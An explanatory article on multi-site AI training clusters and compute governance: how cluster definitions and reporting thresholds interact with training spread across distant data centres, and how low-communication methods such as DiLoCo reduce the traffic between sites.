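# Multi-site AI training clusters and compute governance

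## Training clusters, sites and the governance of compute

A multi-site training cluster is a group of AI chips at two or more data centre campuses, linked and scheduled so that they can all help train the same model. Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the hardware it depends on ("compute" is short for computing power). Much of the thinking about compute governance dates from when developers trained each of their largest models in one place, and some rules were written on that assumption. Companies have since begun to pool chips across sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single site.

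### What a training run needs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, the developer repeatedly feeds data through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit the data better. The chips process a batch of data, compute a small improvement to the weights, exchange that improvement with one another and go on to the next batch.

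FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the total arithmetic operations done, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can do them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly 53,000 times as much and would take a single A100 about a thousand years.

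The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put it at 200,000 chips and 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, it could do in one second about what an A100 chip does in a week, and it would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under six days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its advertised peak.

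A large training run needs many chips, and they have to stay synchronised. If each group of chips trains on its own share of the data, the groups must combine their updates before their versions of the model drift apart. In ordinary training, they do this several times a second. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the research organisation Epoch AI, explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the way adds a fixed delay, and that over long distances even the speed of light in fibre starts to matter. Developers put the chips side by side because short, fast cables avoid most of this delay.

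### From chip to region

Chips sit in servers. Nvidia's DGX H100, for example, holds eight H100 chips (the A100's successor) and draws about 10 kilowatts. Several servers share a rack, which supplies power and a network switch, and racks fill a building. Pilz and Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that a typical new data centre, at 20 megawatts (MW), had room for about 16,000 H100s. Several buildings on one piece of land make a campus, or site. Cloud companies group the sites in one part of a country into a region.

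The word "cluster" refers to chips with fast links between them, and it does not fit neatly into this nesting. One data centre may hold several clusters. Pilz and Heim found few standard definitions in the industry and much ambiguous marketing language.

Counting AI clusters is difficult because it is often unclear where one ends. When Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of some 500 AI supercomputers, they considered defining a system as the chips in one building, on one campus, within a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or in any set of locations that could train a large model together. The building was too narrow, as fast links often join neighbouring buildings. A fixed distance required exact locations that they mostly did not have. The last option best matches what a developer can do with the hardware, but they rejected it because public reports almost never describe the network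 between systems. They chose the campus, and they acknowledge that their data therefore miss training runs that use several campuses.

Other sources define the boundaries differently. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres through satellite imagery and permits, groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. If one company owned two separate campuses five kilometres apart and trained a single model across both, Epoch AI would list one data centre, Pilz and colleagues two supercomputers, and Sastry and colleagues one cluster. These differences are inconvenient in a dataset, but they can determine whether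 a company has any duty under a law that regulates "a cluster".

### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case for compute governance. They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, which AI development also needs.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable. A leading AI supercomputer used to mean tens of thousands of chips, dozens of megawatts of power, a building the size of several football fields and a long permitting process. Single sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's data for November 2026 put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. These estimates change, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated early that month, listed the same site at 946 MW, but a site of either size would be very hard to hide.

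Compute is excludable. Only one user at a time can use a given slice of a chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off by disconnecting the network or the power. Information is harder to restrict because anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their performance, but no one can measure talent in a comparable way. However, there is no standard method for measuring a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler think this matters little in practice as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year, because the choice of method changes the total by much less than that.

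Few companies make advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite 2020 figures showing that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of data centre GPU design above 90%. The Nvidia figure is probably the most outdated, as Google and Amazon now fill large sites with chips of their own design.

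Another reason to focus on training is that it is easier to detect than later use of the model. Once a model exists, users and thieves can run copies on a small amount of hardware, and finding every copy is nearly impossible. The training run happens earlier and uses much more hardware.

Excludability, quantifiability and the short list of suppliers do not depend on where chips are located, but much of their detectability comes from putting so many of them together. Sastry and colleagues noted in a 2024 footnote that training across many data centres, if it became viable, might undermine detectability. They also acknowledged that detection had gaps even with everything in one place. An owner could build underground or inside another industrial plant, and an analyst who finds a data centre still does not know what its chips are doing.

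### Four instruments, and which of them need one place

Governments have four main ways of acting on these properties.

- Run thresholds attach duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous capabilities, to any model whose training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP.
- Cluster thresholds attach duties, usually reporting, to the possession of linked chips above a set capacity in FLOP/s, whatever the owner does with them.
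- Duties on compute providers require companies that rent out AI chips to check who their customers are and to report very large jobs.
- Export controls restrict which chips companies may sell to which countries; the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022.

Of the four, only the cluster threshold has a definition that can depend on location. The others can still become somewhat less effective when hardware is spread out, each for a different reason.

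In March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 MW. If those chips were divided equally among three sites several hundred kilometres apart, with links good enough to train one model, each site would have about 0.67 × 10^20 FLOP/s and would draw about 100 MW.

Splitting a training run across sites does not change whether it crosses a run threshold. A week at peak comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at one site or three, and the developer owes the regulator the same notification. Heim and Koessler list as one merit of training compute that outsiders, especially compute providers, can verify it, but verification is simplest when a single provider hosts the whole run.

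A threshold on cluster size can miss a cluster entirely if it is split across sites. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, called for reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second housed in a single data centre. Colossus in one building would have been at twice that level. None of the three smaller sites reaches it, although together they can train the same model. A regulator could catch all three by defining a cluster by its network links instead, but would then need the information that Pilz and colleagues could not find in public sources.

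When duties fall on providers, the outcome depends on who operates the sites. A company that rents out all three can see the whole job in its own records. If the developer rents from three companies, each handles about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would have to report under a rule covering jobs above 10^26 FLOP. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the money-laundering practice of splitting a deposit into sums too small for the bank to report. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write that providers might detect it from traffic patterns, but that this would be difficult unless they shared information with each other.

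Export controls depend the least on where chips are located. A seller needs the same licence for a chip whether it will be installed with 2,000 others or 200,000. Multi-site training affects the controls indirectly, because a buyer who obtains chips in scattered lots can do more with them if the chips can work together at a distance. But Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant, because the new training methods change how developers can arrange their chips without reducing the number they need.

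A training cluster's hardware is harder to find from outside when it is split across more, smaller sites. If the cluster occupies three 100 MW sites, an analyst with satellite images would probably find all three, because Pilz and Heim estimated that only 110 to 225 data centres of that size or larger existed worldwide in 2023. The images would not show that the three were training one model. If the owner used thirty 10 MW sites instead, each would be hard to pick out from the 335 to 1,325 data centres that Pilz and Heim estimated at that scale, most of which contain no AI supercomputer.

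There is disagreement about how worrying this is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training continues to spread out, the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also reports a more radical objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would therefore require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose work supplies much of the evidence above, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. They said that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, and that laying the fibre to connect many small sites would be a large and visible construction project.

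### Distributed and decentralised training

Part of this disagreement comes from two different things going by the same name. Kryś and colleagues separate them. Distributed training, in their usage, runs across physically distant pools of compute under one coordinating organisation. Decentralised training runs on hardware that a community of contributors provides, with no central coordinator. They arrange the possibilities along two axes, the number of parties that contribute and the number of locations:

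| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised training (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed training (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical; no example | Decentralised training (INTELLECT-1) |

The terms "distributed" and "decentralized" are not used consistently. Engineers have long called training "distributed" if it uses more than one chip, as the training of every large model now does. Transformer's article has "decentralized" in its headline and is mostly about large companies linking their own data centres. Pilz and colleagues use the word in the same way. Readers who see either term in a policy paper have to check which kind of training the author means.

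The number of parties involved in a training run matters at least as much for oversight as the number of sites. When OpenAI trains a model at several sites, it still knows which chips took part and how much compute the run used, and it can stop the run. A regulator may have trouble checking what the company reports, or may have written a rule that misses the arrangement, but it knows whom to contact. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, over the ordinary internet on chips on different continents. Even that run had some central coordination, and Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody had yet achieved a fully decentralised run. If somebody does, there may be nobody for a regulator to notify and nobody who can stop the run. Mueller's objection is strongest in that case and much weaker when applied to a dozen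 companies with billion-dollar campuses. Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers.

Distributed training here means one organisation coordinating a training run across many sites. That organisation may be little known or unwilling to report. The term also covers a developer who splits a run among several providers to stay below their reporting limits. The techniques that let a large company train across its own campuses would work equally well for that developer.

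## How one training run is kept in step across distant sites

Three sites with a third of Colossus each can train one model only if the links between them are good enough. How good the links must be depends on how much data the sites exchange in each training step and how often within a step the chips at one site have to wait for a signal from another.

### One step at several sites

At the start of each training step, every site holds an identical copy of the model's weights. The developer divides the next batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, so that they finish at about the same time. For recent large language models, a batch contains tens of millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

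In the forward pass, each site runs its share of the text through the model from the first layer to the last and measures the error by comparing the model's predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. The gradients differ between sites because each site has processed different text. The sites exchange and average their gradients, and each site applies the average to its own copy of the weights. The copies are then identical again, and the next step can start.

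Apart from rounding, this average is the same gradient a single site would have computed from the whole batch. Distance can slow a synchronous run, but it does not make the finished model worse.

Engineers call the exchange an all-reduce. Every participant starts with its own list of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the lists. Engineers often arrange the participants in a ring, because sending every list to one site to be added up would make that site's links carry all the traffic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the ring that Meta uses between its buildings (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training).

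In a ring of three sites, each site cuts its gradient into three parts. In the first round, each site sends one part to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that part. In the second round, each site passes on its running total. Every site now holds the finished total for one part, and after two more rounds of passing on these totals, every site has all three. With N participants, a ring takes 2(N − 1) rounds, and each participant sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. The amount each participant sends is always less than twice the size of the gradient, but the number of rounds keeps growing as participants are added, which matters over long distances because every round includes a wait.

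A flat ring through every chip at every site would have thousands of rounds. The training software from NVIDIA uses a hierarchical all-reduce instead:

1. Within each site, the chips add up their gradients so that each chip ends up with the site's total for one slice.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with the chips that hold the same slice at the other sites.
3. Within each site, the chips share the finished slices with one another.

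If 1,000 chips at a site each start with a full gradient, each needs to send only a thousandth of it over the long link. The order in which the chips are connected also matters. NVIDIA's *NCCL Deep Dive* explains how the company's communication library chains together the chips inside each data centre and then joins the chains, so a ring through n data centres has only 2(n − 1) connections between them. The library can also spread several rings over different servers, so that no single server carries them all and becomes the bottleneck.

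### Which parts of the work can cross a long link

The explanation so far has assumed that each chip holds a complete copy of the model. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so a single copy is split across many chips, sometimes thousands, and developers combine several ways of splitting it.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across chips, which have to combine their partial results before the next layer can begin, in both the forward and the backward pass. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, every such layer requires a large, irregular exchange in which any chip may need to send data to any other. In *CrossPipe*, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) conclude that both methods are unsuitable for links between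 data centres because they communicate at every layer and leave little computation to run during the delay. They reach the same conclusion about sequence or context parallelism, which splits long texts across chips.

Pipeline parallelism and data parallelism communicate less often. In a pipeline, one group of chips holds the first layers, another holds the next, and only the results at the boundary pass between them. To keep every group busy, the developer splits the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. With data parallelism, each group holds a complete copy of the model, and the groups exchange gradients once per step.

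Developers usually place the chips that exchange the most data closest together. Salpekar and colleagues report that at Meta, messages between racks in the same part of a building take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, while those between parts of a building take 15 times as long and those between buildings 30 times. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, says that bandwidth also falls steeply from one level of the network to the next, and that this drop does more than raw computing power to determine how developers divide a model.

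### Propagation delay and transmission time

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, write the time to send a message as

time = M/B + D/v

where M is the size of the message, B the bandwidth, D the distance and v the speed of the signal. The first term is transmission time, and more fibre or faster equipment will reduce it. The second is propagation delay. Light in ordinary fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 5 microseconds (µs) per kilometre, and extra bandwidth does nothing about that. A shorter route helps, as does hollow-core fibre, which cuts the delay by about a third.

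Whether transmission time or propagation delay dominates depends on the size of the message. A model with 340 billion parameters has a gradient of about 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per number. Over a 1,000 km link at 1 terabit per second (Tbit/s), the gradient takes 5.4 seconds to transmit, and propagation adds only 5 milliseconds (ms). A 1-megabyte message sent the same distance at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes 20 µs to transmit, but propagation adds 5 ms, which is 250 times as long. Long-distance training therefore works best when the software sends a few large messages that do not have to wait for each other.

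Chen and colleagues compare four kinds of connection. The figures for dedicated links are calculations based on the best commercial hardware, and the cloud figures are measurements.

| Connection | Delay | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated link on one campus | up to 10 µs | 800 Gbit/s per port |
| Dedicated link between campuses, up to about 40 km | 10–200 µs | 200 Gbit/s per port |
| Cloud machines in one region | about 1 ms | about 11.3 Gbit/s |
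| Cloud machines in different regions | 30–100 ms | 1.4–5.0 Gbit/s |

A developer who rented machines from three providers to stay below their reporting limits would probably start with something like the setup in the bottom row. To train a large model synchronously, the developer would then need the providers to install dedicated links, and it would be hard for them to do that without noticing what the links were for.

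### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one Oracle data centre in Chicago. It then repeated the training with the GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 ms to travel between the sites and back. The round trip would take only 10 ms through 1,000 km of straight fibre, so the cable route was probably longer or equipment along the way added delay.

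The single site reached 51% utilisation, meaning that training used 51% of the chips' theoretical peak performance. The two sites together reached 49%, or about 96% of the single-site speed.

NVIDIA attributes this to the hierarchical all-reduce and to overlapping communication with computation. The backward pass finishes the last layers first, so their gradients can be sent while the chips are still working on the earlier layers. The software also splits the traffic between sites into chunks and sends them during other work. If the computation lasts long enough, the chips hardly wait for the transfers.

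This is good evidence that synchronous training over 1,000 km can work, but it comes from NVIDIA, which is promoting its own software. NVIDIA does not give the bandwidth of the link, so readers cannot judge how expensive the result was. Its table also lists 375 servers with 8 GPUs each, which makes 3,000 GPUs rather than 3,072.

Papavasileiou and colleagues got a far worse result when they simulated training the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 across two data centres with a total of 8,192 GPUs. At distances below 10 km, nearly all communication could take place while the chips were computing. At 1,000 km of standard fibre, training on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. On A100s it took about 4 times as long, because they compute more slowly and messages have more time to arrive.

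The gap between 26 times and 4% most likely comes from the pattern of communication. The simulated chips synchronised separately for every layer, and Papavasileiou and colleagues left grouping gradients into larger messages for future work. In a smaller simulation with 256 GPUs, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap by at most 0.66%, as one would expect if the chips spend their time waiting for many separate signals. The team works for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and its main finding is that hollow-core fibre performs better, reducing the factor of 26 to about 17. The simulation shows how badly an unsuitable communication pattern can perform, but I would not read it as a limit on distance.

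### Meta's training between buildings

Meta has published the most detailed account from a large developer. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since it trained Llama 4. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between zones, the large groups of racks inside a building. It keeps tensor, expert and context parallelism within a zone.

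The links between buildings can't carry all the data the chips could send at once. Engineers express this as an oversubscription ratio, where 1:8 means the links can carry an eighth of the possible traffic. Meta's ratios for these jobs run from about 1:3 to 1:8, which is workable because only 11.3% of the traffic goes between buildings. Ninety-nine per cent of messages arrive within 40 µs inside a building and within 85 µs between buildings. Ten kilometres of fibre accounts for about 50 µs, so these figures are evidence about neighbouring buildings more than about distant sites. Meta expects to need to connect regions more than 200 km apart, and for those distances the team relied on small experiments and simulations.

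| Evidence | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testbed, 17-billion-parameter dense model | 64 H100s in emulated buildings | At 1:16, data parallelism between buildings gave a 28% speedup over pipeline parallelism |
| Testbed, 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts | 128 H100s | At 1:16, pipeline parallelism gave a 49% speedup over data parallelism |
| Simulation, dense model, less bandwidth | 100,000 GPUs | Pipeline parallelism was up to 6.6% slower at four times Meta's default ratio |
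| Simulation, dense model, more delay | 100,000 GPUs | Raising the delay from 50 to 1,000 µs lengthened steps by 7% with data parallelism and 10% with pipeline parallelism |

A dense model has no separate experts, so every token uses all the weights. The two kinds of model gave opposite results because of what each method sends. With data parallelism, the traffic for each layer of a dense model is proportional to 4H² + 3HF, where H is the width of the model and F the width of the larger inner part of each layer. This traffic does not depend on the number of tokens, so a bigger batch adds none. The size of a pipeline message is proportional to H × S × m, where S is the length of each text and m the number of texts in a microbatch. The chips send new messages for every microbatch, so more microbatches mean more traffic. In Meta's dense test, data parallelism was faster with a batch of 176 texts,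 the gap closed at 88, and the pipeline was faster below that.

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases data-parallel traffic, because the gradient covers every expert, but does not change the size of the results passed between pipeline stages.

Chen and colleagues argue that pipeline parallelism is generally the better choice between data centres. By their count, when each copy of the model processes one text, the gradient of Llama 3 405B, a dense model, is about 24 times as large as the results that cross a pipeline boundary. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, it is about 182 times as large. But a pipeline sends those results again for each text, so on these figures its advantage would disappear once each copy processed about 24 texts per step for Llama, or about 182 for DeepSeek. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Data parallelism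 suits a dense model with a large batch, and a pipeline suits a model with many experts, at least when bandwidth is scarce.

Meta's experiments are small for the conclusions they support. The only distance that Li and colleagues state for an actual training test is 10 km. They used spools of fibre up to 500 km long to time messages among 16 GPUs. They also developed software that searches for the best configuration. Its largest reported speedup over Meta's own settings was about 65%, on the 64-chip testbed. In the simulation of the 100,000-GPU job, the speedup was between 1% and 8%. They considered only methods that leave the result mathematically unchanged, which excludes DiLoCo and similar schemes in which sites synchronise only occasionally.

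### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a design for a 10 GW cluster with about 3.7 million GPUs. Its data centres would sit beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. Nobody has built anything close to this. Epoch AI calls the training "decentralized", although a single organisation would coordinate the run.

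Epoch AI imagines this cluster training a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100 days if the chips run at 30% of their peak speed. Each site holds a full copy of the model, and the sites exchange gradients after every batch.

The calculation has four steps.

1. **Time per batch.** With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each update can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% on top of that for communication, or roughly 250 ms.
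2. **Propagation.** At 5 µs per kilometre, a signal takes 24 ms to go round the ring. By sending data in both directions at once, the sites can complete the all-reduce in the time of one circuit. The switches add a negligible 28 µs per site.
3. **Transmission.** At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Links that carry 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s) in each direction need about 190 ms.
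4. **Total.** The two add up to roughly 215 ms, which Epoch AI gives as about 220 ms. Over 1.8 million updates, that lengthens the run by between four and five days.

A 6 Pbit/s network would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would cost little compared with the rest of the design. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for 4,800 km of buried cable with 120 fibre pairs, and $120 million for switches. The total of $410 million is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

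This estimate leaves out optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. With 64 channels on each of 120 fibre pairs, a link needs 7,680 transceivers at each end, and 23 links need about 353,000. If they cost more than about $1,400 apiece, the network would exceed 1% of construction costs. At $10,000 apiece, it would still be only about 4%.

### How well the design's assumptions hold up

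Batch size matters most. With more tokens in a batch, the chips compute for longer between exchanges, so the exchanges matter less. But a larger batch only makes the gradient more accurate, and past a certain size the extra accuracy helps little. *Power Lines* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the point at which reaching a given quality takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. At this size, Epoch AI's run would use about half of its tokens to reduce the number of steps, though a single-site cluster of 3.7 million GPUs would face much the same trade-off.

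Epoch AI obtained its 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from *Power Lines*. The direction of the extrapolation has good support. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes growth with the square root of the number of training tokens as the standard finding, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also links the growth mainly to the amount of data and not to the size of the model. The exact value is much less certain. *Power Lines* cites another formula, fitted on a model with only 302 million parameters, that gives 0.36 billion tokens for a dataset of this size. The largest batch in the training of DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million. Keeping the other assumptions fixed, the choice has a large effect:

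| Batch size | Time per batch | Length of the 100-day run with a 220 ms exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens (Epoch AI) | 4.8 s | about 105 days |
| 0.36 billion tokens (other formula) | 1.5 s | about 114 days |
| 63 million tokens (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.27 s | about 181 days |

The last row is too pessimistic if the dataset is more than large enough to justify a bigger batch. It still shows that the design depends on training with batches far larger than today's.

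Epoch AI makes the opposite kind of assumption about overlap, supposing that the chips sit idle during the whole exchange, although NVIDIA's test suggests that they could keep working through most of it. Overlap could remove most of the delay in the first two rows of the table. It would also help in the third, but the exchange there takes almost as long as the computation and would be hard to overlap completely. The choice of parallelism also leaves some slack. Epoch AI uses data parallelism and buys enough bandwidth for it, although Meta's tests favour a pipeline for mixture-of-experts models like this one when bandwidth is short.

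The design looks weakest on reliability. Epoch AI assumes that only about one packet of data per exchange needs resending over clean fibre, which adds about 1 ms. Li and colleagues observed that Meta loses packets between regions more than 20 times as often as within a building. When they simulated a loss of 0.02% of packets, raising the delay from 50 to 1,000 µs lengthened steps by 30% with data parallelism and 93% with a pipeline, compared with 7% and 10% on perfect links. At that rate of loss and 4 kilobytes per packet, one exchange in Epoch AI's design would require nearly 7 million packets to be resent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Meta simulated a protocol that resends everything after a lost packet, while Epoch AI assumes one that resends only the lost packet. Uneven delays would also slow training, since a synchronous step waits for the slowest message. NVIDIA's *How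 to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* (2025) attributes uneven delays to the large buffers in ordinary long-distance switches, though NVIDIA sells an alternative.

Chip failures are a bigger problem. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. In a fully synchronous run, one failure stops every chip, and restarting takes about 10 minutes, so only 44% of the time is spent training. To limit this, they divide the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out for repairs and the others keep training. They tested this on 98,000 H100s in four buildings by shutting down one of 12 groups. All training stopped for about three minutes instead of ten, which by their calculation raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

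If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, 3.7 million GPUs would have one about every 30 seconds, or every six steps. A three-minute pause after each failure would leave no time to train, and so would the minute and a half that Salpekar and colleagues expect after fixing two faults in their system. A developer would need a way to drop a failed group almost instantly. A single campus with 3.7 million GPUs would need this just as much, because the problem comes from the number of chips and not the distance between sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that long links add points of failure, and it assumes that coordination within each site is already solved.

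### What a smaller cluster would need

The design's requirements are extreme mostly because its model is enormous. The same arithmetic gives much lower requirements for a cluster like Colossus split among three sites. If the cluster trains a model with 3 trillion parameters, the gradient is 48 terabits. In a two-way ring of three sites, each link carries two-thirds of it in each direction, or 32 terabits. Salpekar and colleagues report a typical step time of 20 seconds for their run at Meta. If steps here take as long and communication may add 5% to each, the sites have one second for the exchange, and propagation around a 1,000 km ring takes only 5 ms of that.

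Each link would therefore need about 32 Tbit/s. One pair of fibres of the kind in Epoch AI's design, with 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, carries 51 Tbit/s. One pair would therefore be enough, assuming clean links and software as good as NVIDIA's, though a careful operator would want a spare. A developer who could lease fibre along an existing route might not have to dig a trench. Heim and Pilz's point about large, visible construction applies to a network of many small sites, but it applies less when a company joins three big ones.

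## Training methods that need little traffic between sites

The three-site version of Colossus needs links of about 32 Tbit/s because its sites exchange a full gradient at every step. In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps before the sites reconcile their copies of the model. This cuts traffic enough that ordinary connections between data centres may suffice. However, the result is no longer mathematically equivalent to a single-site run, so only experiments can show whether the model is as good.

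### DiLoCo

The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced in 2023. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data. It uses a standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. This is the inner optimiser.
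3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The sites average these differences. The average is the outer gradient, Δ = (1/N) × Σ (θ_old − θ_n), where N is the number of sites and θ_n the weights at site n after its H steps.
5. An outer optimiser applies Δ to θ_old, and every site starts the next round from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86 at three sites. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14, so the outer gradient, their average, is 0.10. Subtracting it from 1.00 gives 0.90, the plain average of the three copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight moves faster if the sites keep changing it in the same direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding momentum gives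 much better models than plain averaging.

Exchanging data less often lets the chips spend more of their time computing. A model with 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has 192 Gbit of weights, which take 96 seconds to send over a 2 Gbit/s link. Its gradient is the same size. If a training step takes 5 seconds (an assumption for illustration) and the sites exchange at every step, the chips compute for 5 seconds out of every 101, or 5% of the time. If the sites exchange every 100 steps, the chips compute for 500 seconds and wait for 96, so they compute 84% of the time. With 500 steps between exchanges, the share rises to 96%. The exact traffic depends on the number of sites and the route the data takes, but it doesn't vary enough to change the overall pattern.

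The sites can't train indefinitely without exchanging updates, because their copies of the model drift apart and the average becomes less useful. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that the original DiLoCo experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H but does not lower the peak. In the example, the link is idle for minutes and then carries 192 Gbit while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes each one at a different point in the cycle. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit.

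With 24 fragments and a cycle of 24 steps, the sites in the example send one fragment of 8 Gbit per step. At 2 Gbit/s this takes 4 seconds, less than the 5-second step, so the chips never wait. The averaged values arrive after each site has trained a little further, but Douillard and colleagues say that a short delay hardly affects quality. Developers can also round the outer gradient to 4 bits per number, which reduces the traffic to a quarter.

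The same schedule would greatly reduce the bandwidth that the three-site Colossus needs. Its 3-trillion-parameter model needs each link to carry 32 Tbit in each direction for a full exchange. One of the 24 fragments is 1.3 Tbit, and sending it over a full 20-second step takes about 67 Gbit/s, or 17 Gbit/s with 4-bit rounding. Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 to 5.0 Gbit/s between cloud machines in different regions, so about a dozen machines at each site could together carry the 17 Gbit/s. A developer who split a run among three cloud providers would no longer have to ask them for dedicated links. These figures are calculated, and the published tests have used far smaller models.

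### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both of these methods, if one site slows down or fails, the others still have to wait for it at the next exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this dependence by dividing the chips into "learners", each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains without waiting for the others. A learner can be a whole site or part of one.

A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version of the weights. Learners continually report how many steps they have done and tokens they have processed. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. It then collects the fragment from them, averages their changes, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result to all learners.

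Because learners run at different speeds, the syncer gives each a weight in the average:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Tokens and steps are both counted from the learner's last update of that fragment. If one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps and another 12 million in 12 steps, their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. If the second learner took 24 steps to process its 12 million tokens, the ratio is 4 to 1, because its batches were half as large and smaller batches give noisier gradients.

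Google usually set K to 1, so one working learner was enough to keep the run going. To include more learners, the syncer waits a little longer whenever there is time to spare. Douillard and colleagues call this wait the grace window, and they tested it with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the model averaged 37.6% on vision tests. With K = 1 and no grace window, the chips did useful work 100% of the time, but the syncer mostly merged one learner at a time and the average score fell to 25.7%. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0% and kept the chips fully busy.

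A learner that drops out for a short time catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer absence, it copies the model from a healthy learner while the others keep training. A run that survives the loss of any site would also survive a shutdown order that reached only some of the sites.

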